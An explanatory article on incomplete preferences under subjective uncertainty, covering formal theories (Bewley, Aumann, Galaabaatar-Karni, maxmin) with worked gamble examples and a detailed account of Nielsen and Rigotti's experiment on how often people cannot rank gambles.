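# Incomplete preferences under subjective uncertainty: how often people cannot rank gambles, and why

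## What does it mean to be unable to rank two gambles?

In decision theory and economics, a person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good. Standard theory assumes that people can rank any two options, and textbooks often define rationality as having such a ranking without certain contradictions. Since the 1980s, a few researchers have tested experimentally whether real people can rank any two options, often using gambles for small sums of money. The task is hardest when a gamble depends on an event with no stated probability, because people must then also judge how likely the event is.

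Doubts about the completeness assumption date back to the founding work on choice under risk, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In a passage quoted at the start of Nielsen and Rigotti's (2022) experimental study, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that it may be "more realistic" to allow for someone who can neither say which of two alternatives they prefer nor call them equally desirable. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without the assumption and asked, "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?"

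### Preference, indifference and gaps

Suppose someone is choosing between two health insurance policies. Under policy A, the holder pays the first $5,000 of any hospital bill. Policy B costs $1,200 a year more and covers the whole bill. Economists describe this person's attitude with one relation, weak preference, which they write A ≽ B and read as "A is at least as good as B". They define the other relations by whether the person holds A ≽ B, B ≽ A, both, or neither.

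| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Strict preference for A |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for B |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Incomparability |

Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, a person weakly prefers at least one to the other, which rules out the bottom row. Transitivity is the axiom that whoever weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C. Neither axiom implies the other. Someone may be unable to rank some pairs but be transitive in everything they do rank, or may rank every pair but prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

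People can be unable to rank two options for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) classifies these gaps by whether and how they could close. Some people have a ranking but have not found it yet. Someone choosing between two health insurance policies, for example, would find theirs by going through last year's medical bills. Others could think further and settle on either policy without making a mistake. And some gaps may never close, because the person cannot compare the two options on a common scale. The encyclopedia's example is the destruction of the pyramids of Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Gaps of this last kind seem unlikely with money gambles, since both options pay in dollars, so these gambles are a demanding test for incomplete preferences. If people cannot rank even these, the difficulty does not come from comparing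 unlike goods.

### The small-improvement test

Someone who thinks two insurance policies are equally good and someone who has no idea which is better may both express no preference. The usual way to tell them apart is to make one policy slightly better. Suppose the insurer cuts the yearly premium of policy A by fifty cents, and call the result A+. Anyone would prefer A+ to A, so someone who was exactly indifferent between A and B should now prefer A+ to B. If they still express no preference between A+ and B, they were not indifferent between A and B.

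van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, trace the idea to a 1954 remark by the statistician Leonard Savage. Philosophers often discuss it through Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist: a slightly better legal career need not settle the matter. The argument rests on one premise about consistency, which is that whoever prefers A+ to A, and is indifferent between A and B, must prefer A+ to B. van Hees and colleagues prove that the inference to incomparability is valid for a given trio of options exactly when the premise holds for that trio.

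The premise is weaker than full transitivity, but it can fail. The encyclopedia describes an old puzzle about 1,000 cups of coffee, in which cup 0 has no sugar, cup 1 has one grain, and so on up to cup 999. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste a single grain, so she is indifferent between neighbouring cups, yet she clearly prefers cup 0 to cup 999. Let cup *k* be the first one she can tell apart from cup 0. She prefers cup 0 to cup *k* and is indifferent between cups *k* and *k* − 1, but she does not prefer cup 0 to cup *k* − 1, because she cannot taste the difference. An experimenter who started from cups *k* and *k* − 1, and offered cup 0 as the improvement on cup *k*, would wrongly conclude that she cannot rank the two original cups, when she is indifferent between them.

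People can notice fifty cents, unlike a grain of sugar, but someone comparing policies that differ by thousands of dollars may ignore it. If a person still states no preference after one option is improved, that is good evidence that they cannot rank the options only if they noticed the improvement and cared about it.

### Gambles, odds and attitudes to risk

A gamble is an option whose money payoff depends on an uncertain event. The gamble (a, b) pays $a if the event doesn't happen and $b if it does. The event Nielsen and Rigotti used was that Merriam-Webster's Word of the Day on a set future date would be a verb. Two of their gambles were (14, 2) and (9, 11).

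The standard way to rank gambles is by expected utility. If π is the probability of the event and u(x) is the value the person attaches to having $x, then

expected utility of (a, b) = (1 − π) · u(a) + π · u(b),

and the person prefers whichever gamble scores higher. Suppose the chance of a verb is one in three. On average (14, 2) then pays $10 and (9, 11) pays about $9.67. A risk-neutral person, for whom utility rises in step with money, picks (14, 2). A risk-averse person gets less from each extra dollar than from the one before, and so gives up some average payoff for safety. If their utility is the square root of the amount, (14, 2) is as good to them as $8.80 for certain and (9, 11) is as good as $9.64, so they pick (9, 11).

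The ranking also depends on the odds. If the chance of a verb rises to 40%, even the risk-neutral person switches to (9, 11), because its average is now $9.80, compared with $9.20 for (14, 2). So a person needs both a belief about the event and an attitude to risk before the formula can rank the gambles, and vagueness about either could leave them unable to choose a ranking. Truman Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences attributes the vagueness to beliefs, while Aumann's attributes it to tastes.

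### When nobody states the probability

Economists call uncertainty subjective when people have to form their own beliefs about the odds, rather than knowing them as they do with a fair die or a roulette wheel. For example, nobody knows the probability that next Thursday's word will be a verb. Nielsen and Rigotti gave their subjects a list of 30 recent words, 10 of them verbs, and let them judge for themselves how likely that was.

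Savage (1954) proved that anyone whose choices obey a certain list of axioms acts as if they had attached an exact probability to every event and then maximised expected utility. But his first axiom includes completeness. As Cailloux and Destercke (2017) observe in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, the theory assumes that people can compare any two acts and derives the probabilities from there. It therefore cannot serve as evidence that people have a complete ranking.

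Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people do not wish to obey Savage's axioms. In one, Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of one drawn ball wins $100. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred to draw from Urn II whether they were betting on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from Urn I fits both preferences, because together they imply that red and black each have less than an even chance in that urn, and the two chances must add up to one.

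Ellsberg's better-known example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow now wins under both. The switch violates Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two gambles share should not affect their ranking.

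These bets were hypothetical, and Ellsberg put them mostly to economists and decision theorists at seminars, so the answers don't show how common the pattern is. He wanted considered answers, and several people, including Savage, kept theirs after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms.

Ellsberg used the word ambiguity for this kind of uncertainty, which a person does not, or cannot, sum up in a single probability. Someone facing ambiguity may be unable to rank two gambles, or may have a cautious rule that ranks them all. The people who preferred Urn II had no trouble ranking the bets. Ellsberg called their behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and thought that a simple decision rule could describe it.

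### Why choices hide gaps

Suppose the insurance buyer has to choose a policy today and signs for policy B. An observer who sees only the signature will record that B is at least as good as A for the buyer. The revealed-preference tradition in economics comes close to defining preference this way. On the simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X is at least as good as Y if the person picks X from some set that also contains Y. If the person is offered every pair and must choose each time, the resulting relation is complete, regardless of what the person was thinking.

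In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) call completeness "almost a truism" when economists infer preferences from choices, because no single choice between two options can refute it. The axiom still has some content, since it implies that a person will choose the same way again under the same conditions. Gilboa and colleagues also give the usual reason for keeping it, which is that the person will eventually decide, and a theory that leaves the options unranked can't predict what they will choose.

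Cailloux and Destercke propose a stricter definition, under which a person prefers one option to another, or finds them equal, only if that judgment stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. Completeness then becomes testable, and it fails when people answer the same question differently on different occasions, as they often do. But a changed answer then counts as incompleteness even if it came from a lapse of attention. Cailloux and Destercke grant that, on this evidence alone, one could still model people as having complete preferences with some random fluctuation.

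Most experiments use forced choice, in which subjects must pick one of two options and cannot report that they are indifferent or unable to rank them. Experimenters can add an "I don't know" button, but they must then decide what subjects earn by pressing it. If subjects earn nothing, few will press it. If a random draw picks the option for them, Nielsen and Rigotti warn, some may press the button because they like randomising, and the experiment then measures that taste rather than inability to rank. If no answer affects earnings, subjects have little reason to think hard about any of them.

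### Paying people for their answers

Experimental economists tend to distrust answers that don't affect what subjects are paid, and two payment methods are common in this literature. The simpler one is to have subjects make many decisions and pay them for only one, drawn at random. If the experimenter paid for every decision, subjects could hedge across questions. For example, somebody who picked (14, 2) in one question and (2, 14) in the next would collect $16 whatever the word of the day was. When only one decision counts, subjects have good reason to treat each question as if it were the only one.

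Paying subjects for one randomly chosen question can affect their choices under ambiguity. Suppose a subject bets on red from Ellsberg's unknown urn in one question and on black from the same urn in another, and a fair coin decides which bet counts. If the share of red balls is r, the chance of winning is ½ · r + ½ · (1 − r), which is one half for every r. The payment scheme has combined two bets with unknown odds into one with known odds. A subject who notices this may choose differently from one who faces a single bet, and an experimenter could wrongly attribute the difference to preferences.

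Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed the other device in 1964 to get people to state honest numbers, such as the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble, or how likely they think an event is. To measure a belief, the experimenter can give the subject a bet that pays $5 if the word is a verb. The subject then names their probability equivalent for the bet, which is the known chance of winning $5 that would be exactly as good. The experimenter draws a percentage at random. If the draw is higher than the subject's figure, the subject swaps the bet for a lottery that pays $5 with the drawn chance. Otherwise they keep the bet.

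Subjects do best by stating their true figure because the stated figure decides only whether the swap takes place, not how good the lottery is. If a subject whose true figure is 33% says 50% and the draw is 40%, they keep the bet and miss a better lottery. If they say 20% and the draw is 25%, they give up the bet for a worse lottery. Nielsen and Rigotti used a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, with a bet worth $5, to pay for stated beliefs about the word of the day.

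The argument for honesty assumes that the subject has a single number to report. Someone who finds everything between 30% and 40% equally defensible must still write down one number. If they write 35%, they give the same answer as someone who is certain of 35%.

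## How do formal theories describe preferences with gaps?

Suppose a subject, Ana, thinks the chance of a verb is somewhere between 30% and 40%, and has no reason to favour any number in that range. In the main theories of incomplete preferences, she calculates the expected utility of each gamble repeatedly, and prefers one gamble to another only if its expected utility is higher every time. In Bewley's theory, she uses a different probability from her range each time. In theories that follow Aumann, the utility function changes instead, and a more recent theory varies both.

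### Vague beliefs

Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, set out to give a rigorous form to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. In his theory a person has one utility function u and a set Π of probabilities. Write EU(f; π, u) for the expected utility of gamble f when the event has probability π. Then

f ≽ g if and only if EU(f; π, u) ≥ EU(g; π, u) for every π in Π.

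If f does better than the other gamble under some probabilities in the set and worse under others, the person cannot rank the two. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, apply this rule to trading. They note that if a person's preferences are complete, the set contains just one probability and the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Suppose Ana is risk-neutral, so she values each gamble at its average payoff. The two gambles from Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment are g = (14, 2) and f = (9, 11), and f' = (9.5, 11.5) is f with fifty cents added to both payoffs.

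| Gamble | Worth at a 30% chance of a verb | Worth at a 40% chance of a verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| g = (14, 2) | $10.40 | $9.20 |
| f = (9, 11) | $9.60 | $9.80 |
| f' = (9.5, 11.5) | $10.10 | $10.30 |
| (10, 12) | $10.60 | $10.80 |

Ana cannot rank f and g, because g is better if the chance of a verb is below 5/14, or about 36%, and f is better if it is above. She prefers f' to f, since it pays more whatever the word is. But the extra fifty cents only lowers the crossing point to about 32%, which is still inside her range, so she cannot rank f' and g either. People use the small-improvement test to detect this pattern, which arises here even though Ana notices and cares about the fifty cents.

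Adding a dollar to both of f's payoffs gives (10, 12), which Ana prefers to g because it beats g at every probability from 30% to 40%. Any increase above 80 cents, g's lead over f at 30%, would be enough. She would prefer g if both of f's payoffs fell by more than 60 cents. Between these thresholds is a $1.40 range of changes to f that leave her unable to rank the two gambles. Halving the width of her probability range would halve this range too.

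Bewley worked in a framework due to Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963), in which a gamble can pay out tickets for a lottery with known odds as well as cash. He dropped completeness and kept the other axioms. Besides transitivity, the main ones are:

- Independence: if f is at least as good as g, then a coin toss between f and some third gamble is at least as good as a coin toss between g and that same gamble. The same goes for a coin with any other odds.
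- Continuity: rankings do not jump when payoffs or odds change very slightly.
- Monotonicity: if f's prize is at least as good as g's whether or not the event happens, then f is at least as good as g.

He also kept completeness for lotteries with known odds. Ana has only one utility function, so she can rank any two gambles once she knows their odds.

Continuity is harder to preserve when preferences have gaps than in standard theory. If exactly 80 cents is added to both payoffs of f, the new gamble ties with g at 30% and beats it at every higher probability, so by the formula above Ana strictly prefers it to g. If one cent less is added, she cannot rank the two. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, cite a 1971 theorem by David Schmeidler which implies that some jump of this kind is unavoidable, because a ranking must be complete if weak and strict preference are both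 continuous in the usual senses. Theorists therefore choose which of the two to keep continuous. Bewley took strict preference as basic and required f to have strictly higher expected utility at every probability, so in his version Ana does not yet prefer f when exactly 80 cents is added.

### Vague attitudes to risk

Now suppose the experimenter tells Ana that the chance of a verb is exactly one third. Vague beliefs can no longer cause a gap, but she may still be unsure how much risk she wants to take. The corresponding rule fixes π and uses a set U of utility functions:

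f ≽ g if and only if EU(f; π, u) ≥ EU(g; π, u) for every u in U.

Suppose Ana takes two attitudes to risk seriously. One is risk neutrality, or linear utility, under which g is worth $10 and f is worth $9.67. The other is logarithmic utility, u(x) = ln x, under which every doubling of the payoff adds the same amount of utility. This is strong risk aversion for sums this small. It makes g only as good as $7.32 for certain, because of the one-in-three chance of getting $2, and f as good as $9.62. Ana cannot rank the two gambles because linear utility favours g and logarithmic utility favours f.

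This time the extra fifty cents makes Ana prefer f' to g, because at a one-third chance of a verb, f' is worth $10.17 with linear utility and $10.12 with logarithmic utility, while g is worth at most $10. An experimenter who used fifty cents as the small improvement would therefore detect Ana's gap from vague beliefs but miss her gap from vague tastes. A subject whose ranking changes after a small improvement may still have a gap that is narrower than the improvement.

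Nielsen and Rigotti credit the rule with many utility functions to Aumann, but his result was weaker. He looked for a single utility function that agrees with every ranking a person has, so that a lottery the person strictly prefers to another also has higher expected utility. But a lottery can have higher expected utility without the person preferring it. For example, linear utility agrees with all of Ana's preferences, but it also ranks g above f, which Ana does not. Someone who knew only Aumann's function could not tell which pairs she cannot rank.

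Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that the result holds in both directions. In a 2002 draft, which carries the name Manolo Sr., the theorem covers lotteries with known odds over prizes such as any sum between two limits. A transitive ranking of these lotteries satisfies independence and continuity exactly when some set of utility functions produces it by the rule above. The axioms do not require completeness, even in part. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, restate the theorem for a finite number of prizes and add that the ranking is complete exactly when one utility function is enough.

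The draft also shows to what extent a person's rankings determine the set of utility functions. Rescaling a function in the set, or adding a weighted average of two functions in it, doesn't change any ranking. So if Ana's set consists of a linear function, a logarithmic function and mixtures of the two, she only has to check the linear and logarithmic ones to compare two gambles.

A larger set of utility functions leaves more pairs unranked. At the extreme, someone might insist only that more money is better than less, and so admit every increasing utility function. This person prefers one lottery to another only if, for every sum of money, the first gives at least as good a chance of winning that sum or more, and a better chance for some sums. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. By this standard, f' still beats f, but f would need five dollars added to both payoffs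 to beat g.

### Vague about both

Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, gave axioms for preferences that combine the two kinds of vagueness:

f ≽ g if and only if EU(f; π, u) ≥ EU(g; π, u) for every π in Π and every u in U.

If Ana is unsure whether the chance of a verb is nearer 30% or 40%, and also unsure whether to be risk-neutral, she has four extreme cases to check. The table gives the sure amount that would be as good as each gamble.

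| Chance of a verb | Utility | g = (14, 2) | f = (9, 11) | Better gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | Linear | $10.40 | $9.60 | g |
| 40% | Linear | $9.20 | $9.80 | f |
| 30% | Logarithmic | $7.81 | $9.56 | f |
| 40% | Logarithmic | $6.43 | $9.75 | f |

Three of the four favour f, but the rule requires unanimity, so Ana cannot rank the pair. The bottom two rows also show that vague beliefs need not produce a gap. If she were sure that her utility was logarithmic, she would prefer f to g at both ends of her range. An experimenter therefore cannot conclude from a subject's vague beliefs alone that the subject is unable to rank a given pair of gambles.

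The formula assumes that any belief can be combined with any attitude to risk, which can affect whether a person can rank two gambles. Suppose Ana wavers between two outlooks. In one she thinks the chance of a verb is 40% and is risk-neutral, and in the other she thinks it is 30% and has logarithmic utility. Both outlooks favour f, so if only these two count, she prefers f to g. The gap appears only when she must also consider a 30% chance with risk neutrality, a combination that belongs to neither outlook.

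Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, thought that the version with two freely combined sets lacked a compelling basis in axioms, though it arises naturally when analysts assess beliefs and tastes separately. The more general version, with a set of matched pairs, is mathematically awkward because the average of two belief-and-taste pairs is usually not another such pair, whereas the average of two probabilities is a probability. If Ana averaged her two outlooks, she would get one utility curve for money received when the word is a verb and a different one for when it isn't. Nau shows that dropping completeness from the Anscombe-Aumann axioms allows such hybrids. To exclude them, he had to strengthen the axiom that people rank prizes the same way whatever happens. The stronger axiom seems harmless for Ana, since a word's part of speech has no obvious bearing on what ten dollars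 is worth to her, but it would be less so for an event like falling ill.

Galaabaatar and Karni's theorem covers only finite sets of prizes, as *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences via Convex Vector Optimization* (2019) notes. Dino Borie later proved a version in Savage's framework that is more flexible about outcomes.

Someone who is vague only about beliefs can still rank all gambles with known odds, and someone who is vague only about tastes can still say which of two events they would rather bet $10 on, because all their utility functions rank $10 above nothing. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, found a condition of partial completeness that covers both cases. They prove that if a ranking satisfies this condition, independence and continuity, its gaps come entirely from beliefs or entirely from tastes,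 so it can be represented by either one utility function with a set of probabilities or one probability with a set of utility functions. A person who is vague about both, as Galaabaatar and Karni allow, must therefore violate partial completeness. The theorem doesn't establish which case describes real people, and Nielsen and Rigotti ran part of their experiment with stated odds to find out.

### Ranking everything by the worst case

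A person can have a set of probabilities and still rank every pair of gambles. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known rule of this kind in 1989, under the name maxmin expected utility. The person values each gamble by its lowest expected utility over the set,

V(f) = the minimum of EU(f; π, u) over all π in Π,

and prefers the gamble with the higher V. Let Ana go back to linear utility and a chance of a verb between 30% and 40%. The worst case for g is 40%, where it is worth $9.20. For f and f' the worst case is 30%, where they are worth $9.60 and $10.10. So she ranks f' first, then f, then g.

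If Bewley's rule ranks two gambles, maxmin never reverses the order, since a gamble that does at least as well on every probability also does at least as well in its worst case. The two rules differ on the pairs that Bewley's does not rank. Suppose both payoffs of f fall by 40 cents, to (8.6, 10.6). Its worst case is then $9.20, the same as g's, so Ana is indifferent under maxmin, and adding one cent to either gamble would make her prefer it. Under Bewley's rule she cannot rank the pair, even with the extra cent. In principle, an experimenter can therefore tell the two rules apart by slightly improving one of the gambles.

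Maxmin satisfies completeness but violates independence. Ana, who follows maxmin, is indifferent between g and a sure $9.20. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets g or the gamble (2, 14). Each gamble pays well exactly when the other pays badly, so the toss averages $8 whether or not the word is a verb. A toss between $9.20 and (2, 14) averages $5.60 if the word is not a verb and $11.60 if it is, and its lowest expected value across the probabilities she considers is $7.40. Ana therefore prefers the first toss, though independence requires her to be indifferent. Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced independence with certainty independence, which requires only that mixing two gambles with the same sure prospect leaves their ranking unchanged. A sure prospect cannot act as a hedge, so maxmin satisfies this weaker axiom. Bewley's rule satisfies full independence, because at each probability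 the mixing adds the same amount to both gambles' expected values.

The two rules also differ in Ellsberg's two-urn problem. Suppose someone thinks that between 40% and 60% of the balls in Urn I are red. A $100 bet on red then pays between $40 and $60 on average from Urn I, and $50 on average from Urn II. Under maxmin the person values the Urn I bet at $40, so they choose Urn II. They also choose Urn II when betting on black, and most of Ellsberg's respondents made the same two choices. Under Bewley's rule the person cannot rank the urns for either colour, so the rule does not explain why people would favour Urn II. Gilboa and colleagues treat the rules as complementary, and derive maxmin as a way to complete a Bewley-style ranking.

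### Keeping what one has

Bewley's rule does not determine what people will do when they cannot rank their options, so he added a separate assumption, inertia. People keep the status quo unless they prefer an alternative, which in his theory means that the alternative is better under every probability in their set. If Ana holds g, she declines to exchange it for f or f' but accepts (10, 12). If she starts with f, she declines g. If her preferences were complete and she had no attachment to what she holds, she would refuse both exchanges between f and g only if she thought the two gambles equally good.

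Inertia also produces a gap between buying and selling prices. A ticket that pays $10 if the word is a verb is worth between $3 and $4 to Ana. She buys it only for less than $3, sells it only for more than $4 if she already owns it, and does not trade at prices in between. A risk-neutral person who puts the chance at exactly 35% would buy at any price below $3.50 and sell at any price above it.

Without such an assumption, a series of trades could leave Ana worse off. Suppose she holds f' and someone offers her g in exchange. She cannot rank the two, so the unanimity rule allows the swap. The person then offers her f for g, and the rule allows that too. She ends up with f, which pays fifty cents less than f' whatever the word is. Under inertia, she refuses the first offer and keeps f'.

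The inertia assumption helps only when there is a status quo. A subject who sees f and g side by side on a screen owns neither, so the assumption does not predict which one they will pick.

Karni and Vierø study inertia in a simple market with two tickets, one paying $1 if an event happens and one paying $1 if it doesn't. An investor starts with equal numbers of both, and so faces no risk. With Ana's beliefs, keeping these holdings is acceptable as long as the price of the verb ticket is between about 43% and 67% of the price of the other ticket, limits that correspond to odds of 30 to 70 and 40 to 60. For an investor certain that the chance of a verb is one third, keeping them is acceptable only at a price ratio of 50%. Outside the wider range, an investor with Ana's beliefs trades, but the theory identifies only a set of possible new portfolios. Karni and Vierø find that both the inertia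 and this unpredictability grow as beliefs and tastes become vaguer.

### How large is a gap?

Incomplete preferences differ in degree, and some people who have them may still rank nearly everything. Karni and Vierø propose three measures of this difference, each the length of an interval.

To measure incompleteness in beliefs, they compare a bet on the event with lotteries that offer the same two prizes at known odds. Ana prefers the verb bet to any lottery with less than a 30% chance of winning, and prefers any lottery with more than a 40% chance to the bet. Between 30% and 40% she cannot rank them, so her belief incompleteness is 10 percentage points. Under Galaabaatar and Karni's theory, this figure equals the width of her range of probabilities for the event and does not depend on the prizes or her attitude to risk. The procedure can therefore measure beliefs separately from tastes,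 even when a person's tastes are also vague.

To measure incompleteness that comes from tastes, Karni and Vierø compare a lottery with known odds to sure amounts of money. If the chance of a verb is one third and Ana's possible utility functions range from linear to logarithmic, she cannot rank g against any sure amount between $7.32 and $10, an interval of $2.68. For f the interval is about four cents, because f carries so little risk that her attitude to risk hardly matters. For small risks, the interval's width is roughly half the lottery's variance times the difference between the person's highest and lowest degrees of risk aversion.

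The overall measure compares a bet on the event itself with sure amounts, so both kinds of vagueness affect it. In the four-row case above, Ana cannot rank g against any sum from $6.43 to $10.40, a width of $3.97. In general, the overall measure is not the sum of the other two, because the range of beliefs affects how risky the bet looks.

To elicit these intervals, Karni and Vierø design payment schemes that reward subjects for reporting both ends truthfully, instead of a single number.

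They also show that the balance between the two sources depends on the stakes. If an experimenter halves the difference between a bet's two payoffs, the part of the gap that comes from beliefs also halves, but the part from tastes falls to roughly a quarter of its size. So if people follow this theory and their attitudes to risk are smooth, nearly all of any gap in their ranking of very small bets should come from vague beliefs.

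## How many people say they cannot rank simple gambles?

Nielsen and Rigotti showed 639 people pairs of gambles and let them answer that they did not know how to rank a pair. About 39% gave that answer at least once, but it made up less than 3% of all answers.

### The gambles and the questions

Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 119 people in May 2021, 382 in November 2021 and 138 in August 2022 through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. All were US nationals who had already taken part in at least 50 studies and had an approval rate of at least 98%, so they were more practised at this sort of task than the general public. The experiment took 35 minutes on average and paid $5. Each subject also had a one-in-ten chance of a bonus that depended on their answers, and the bonuses paid averaged $12.10.

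The gambles depended on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later would be a verb. Nielsen and Rigotti wanted an event outside their control, so that online subjects would not suspect them of rigging it or already knowing the outcome. They also wanted people to form different views about the odds, but for many unfamiliar events, such as whether a distant city will be warmer than a given temperature, people tend to say fifty-fifty.

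There were 25 gambles, ranging from a sure $9, written (9, 9), to lopsided ones such as (17, 1) and (5, 19). Subjects compared all 25 with (9, 11) in one block of questions and with (14, 2) in another. Both reference gambles were among the 25, so each was compared once with itself, leaving 48 questions about two different gambles. The pair (9, 11) and (14, 2) came up in both blocks.

Nielsen and Rigotti chose the gambles so that many pairs would be hard to rank for people who put the chance of a verb at around one in three and had linear or logarithmic utility. For a risk-neutral person who thinks the chance is exactly one third, six of the 48 pairs tie. For example, (7, 16) and (14, 2) both average $10. Under Bewley's rule, that person could not rank any of the six if they thought the chance could be even slightly higher or slightly lower than one third. Other pairs were easy, such as (10,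 13) and (9, 11), where the first pays more whatever the word is. The share of unranked pairs therefore applies to this set of questions, not to pairs of gambles in general.

In each question, subjects could give one of four answers:

- "I rank Gamble 1 above Gamble 2"
- "I rank Gamble 2 above Gamble 1"
- "I rank Gambles 1 and 2 exactly the same"
- "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2"

Nielsen and Rigotti treat the third answer as indifference and the fourth as an incomplete preference. They shuffled the order of the answers on every screen.

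Each subject also answered the same 50 questions as forced choices, with only the first two answers available. Subjects who were indifferent or unsure were told to choose whichever answer fitted best. Each subject completed the two formats in random order. The forced choices are mainly used to check whether people contradict the rankings they gave in the other format, and nearly all of them did at least once.

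### What a "don't know" answer earns

Nielsen and Rigotti did not pay subjects directly for their answers to the four-answer questions, because they would have had to decide how much a "don't know" should pay. Instead, they told subjects that their answers would teach an algorithm what sort of gambles they liked. If one of these answers was selected for payment, the algorithm would use what it had learned to choose a gamble for the subject in a question the subject had never seen. The algorithm would not use "don't know" answers.

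Other researchers had used similar schemes for a different purpose. In a 2019 study, Kessler and colleagues had employers rate résumés they knew were fictional, then used the ratings to match the employers with real students about to graduate. The employers had a reason to rate the résumés carefully because they wanted good matches.

The same logic gives Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects a reason to answer honestly. A subject who definitely prefers (8, 17) to (9, 11) would want the algorithm to take that into account, but one who has no idea which is better would rather leave the question out, since a guess might distort the estimate. The gamble they receive comes from a different question, so the experimenters never have to choose for them between two gambles they could not rank.

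These incentives are weak, though. Each subject had a one-in-ten chance of a bonus averaging $12.10, which works out to about $1.21 per subject, spread over some hundred answers. The scheme also doesn't specify how unsure people must be before they say "don't know". If two people lean slightly towards the same gamble, one could reasonably report a preference for it while the other says "don't know".

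The other payments were conventional. If a forced choice was selected for payment, the subject received the gamble they had picked. If the stated belief about the word was selected, Nielsen and Rigotti determined the payment with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

### Two versions of the algorithm

For the 138 people in the last wave, the algorithm fitted a utility function to each person's answers. It assumed constant relative risk aversion, a standard family of functions with a single parameter r:

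u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r), or ln x when r = 1.

At r = 0 a person is risk-neutral, and a higher r means more risk aversion. The algorithm estimated each subject's r by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the subject's answers most probable. It then used that r to predict whether the subject would prefer (14, 2) or (9, 5), and the subject received the predicted favourite. This payment question was the same for everyone, but subjects did not know what it was.

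This version has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that everybody's attitude to risk fits a one-parameter formula. Someone who can rank every pair, but whose preferences have some other shape, might do better by misreporting a few answers to correct the estimate. Second, the algorithm must rank the two options in the payment question even if the subject cannot. For example, when Ana is vague about both the odds and her attitude to risk, (14, 2) is better than (9, 5) in three of her four extreme cases, but worse with logarithmic utility and a 40% chance of a verb. She cannot rank the two, so if this were the payment question, the algorithm would impose the kind of forced choice that Nielsen and Rigotti were trying to avoid.

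The payment question also makes many answers irrelevant to what a subject earns. If the chance of a verb is one third, (14, 2) is the better gamble for anyone whose r is below about 0.97, which is close to logarithmic utility. A subject's answers affect their payment only if they can move the estimate of r from one side of that value to the other. Subjects could not exploit this because they did not know the payment question.

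The version for the first two waves, 501 people in all, used no formula for utility. It kept two lists for each subject, a "better-than set" and a "worse-than set", and started each with ten random gambles whose payoffs lay between $0 and $20. The subject's answers then changed the lists:

1. If the subject ranked a gamble above the reference, the algorithm added between $1 and $5 (usually $1) to both of its payoffs and put the result in the better-than set, in place of one of the gambles there. A subject who preferred (8, 17) to (9, 11) would typically get (9, 18) in the set.
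2. If the subject ranked the reference higher, the algorithm subtracted a similar amount from both payoffs of the other gamble and put the result in the worse-than set.
3. If the subject was indifferent, it did both.
4. If the subject did not know, it changed nothing.

At payment, a random draw picked one of the two sets with equal probability. If it picked the worse-than set, the subject received the reference gamble. If it picked the better-than set, the subject received a random gamble from that set.

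This version never requires a choice between gambles that the subject left unranked. Its weakness is that answers change what the subject can win. If the starting gambles are spread evenly between $0 and $20, they pay $10 on average either way, so replacing one with (9, 18) is usually an improvement. But a subject who imagined that the set began with gambles like (18, 18) would be better off never reporting that any gamble was better than the reference. Nielsen and Rigotti saw no reason for people to believe this, but could not rule it out. They also point out that subjects had no financial reason to report that the reference was better, because the worse-than set paid out the reference regardless.

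### Do these weaknesses affect the answers?

A payment scheme is incentive compatible if subjects can never gain by answering untruthfully. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that neither version meets this standard for every possible belief and preference. But the two versions have nearly opposite weaknesses, so they argue that the two groups should have answered differently if subjects had been exploiting those weaknesses. Instead, "don't know" made up 2.6% of answers under one version and 2.7% under the other.

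This is only weak evidence against gaming, because most subjects did not know how their version worked. The instructions explained the general idea with an example: if a subject preferred $5 to $4, the algorithm would infer that the subject likes more money. Subjects had to click a button to see the details, and 27% did.

Nielsen and Rigotti also ran the maximum-likelihood version with 166 further subjects and showed all of them the details. Of these, 31% reported at least one gap, compared with 41% when reading the details was optional. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it may not be real. If it is, how much the experimenter explains can change the share of people who report gaps by ten points. They suspect that the technical language confused some subjects or scared them off. Subjects who did report gaps reported them about as often as those in the optional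 version.

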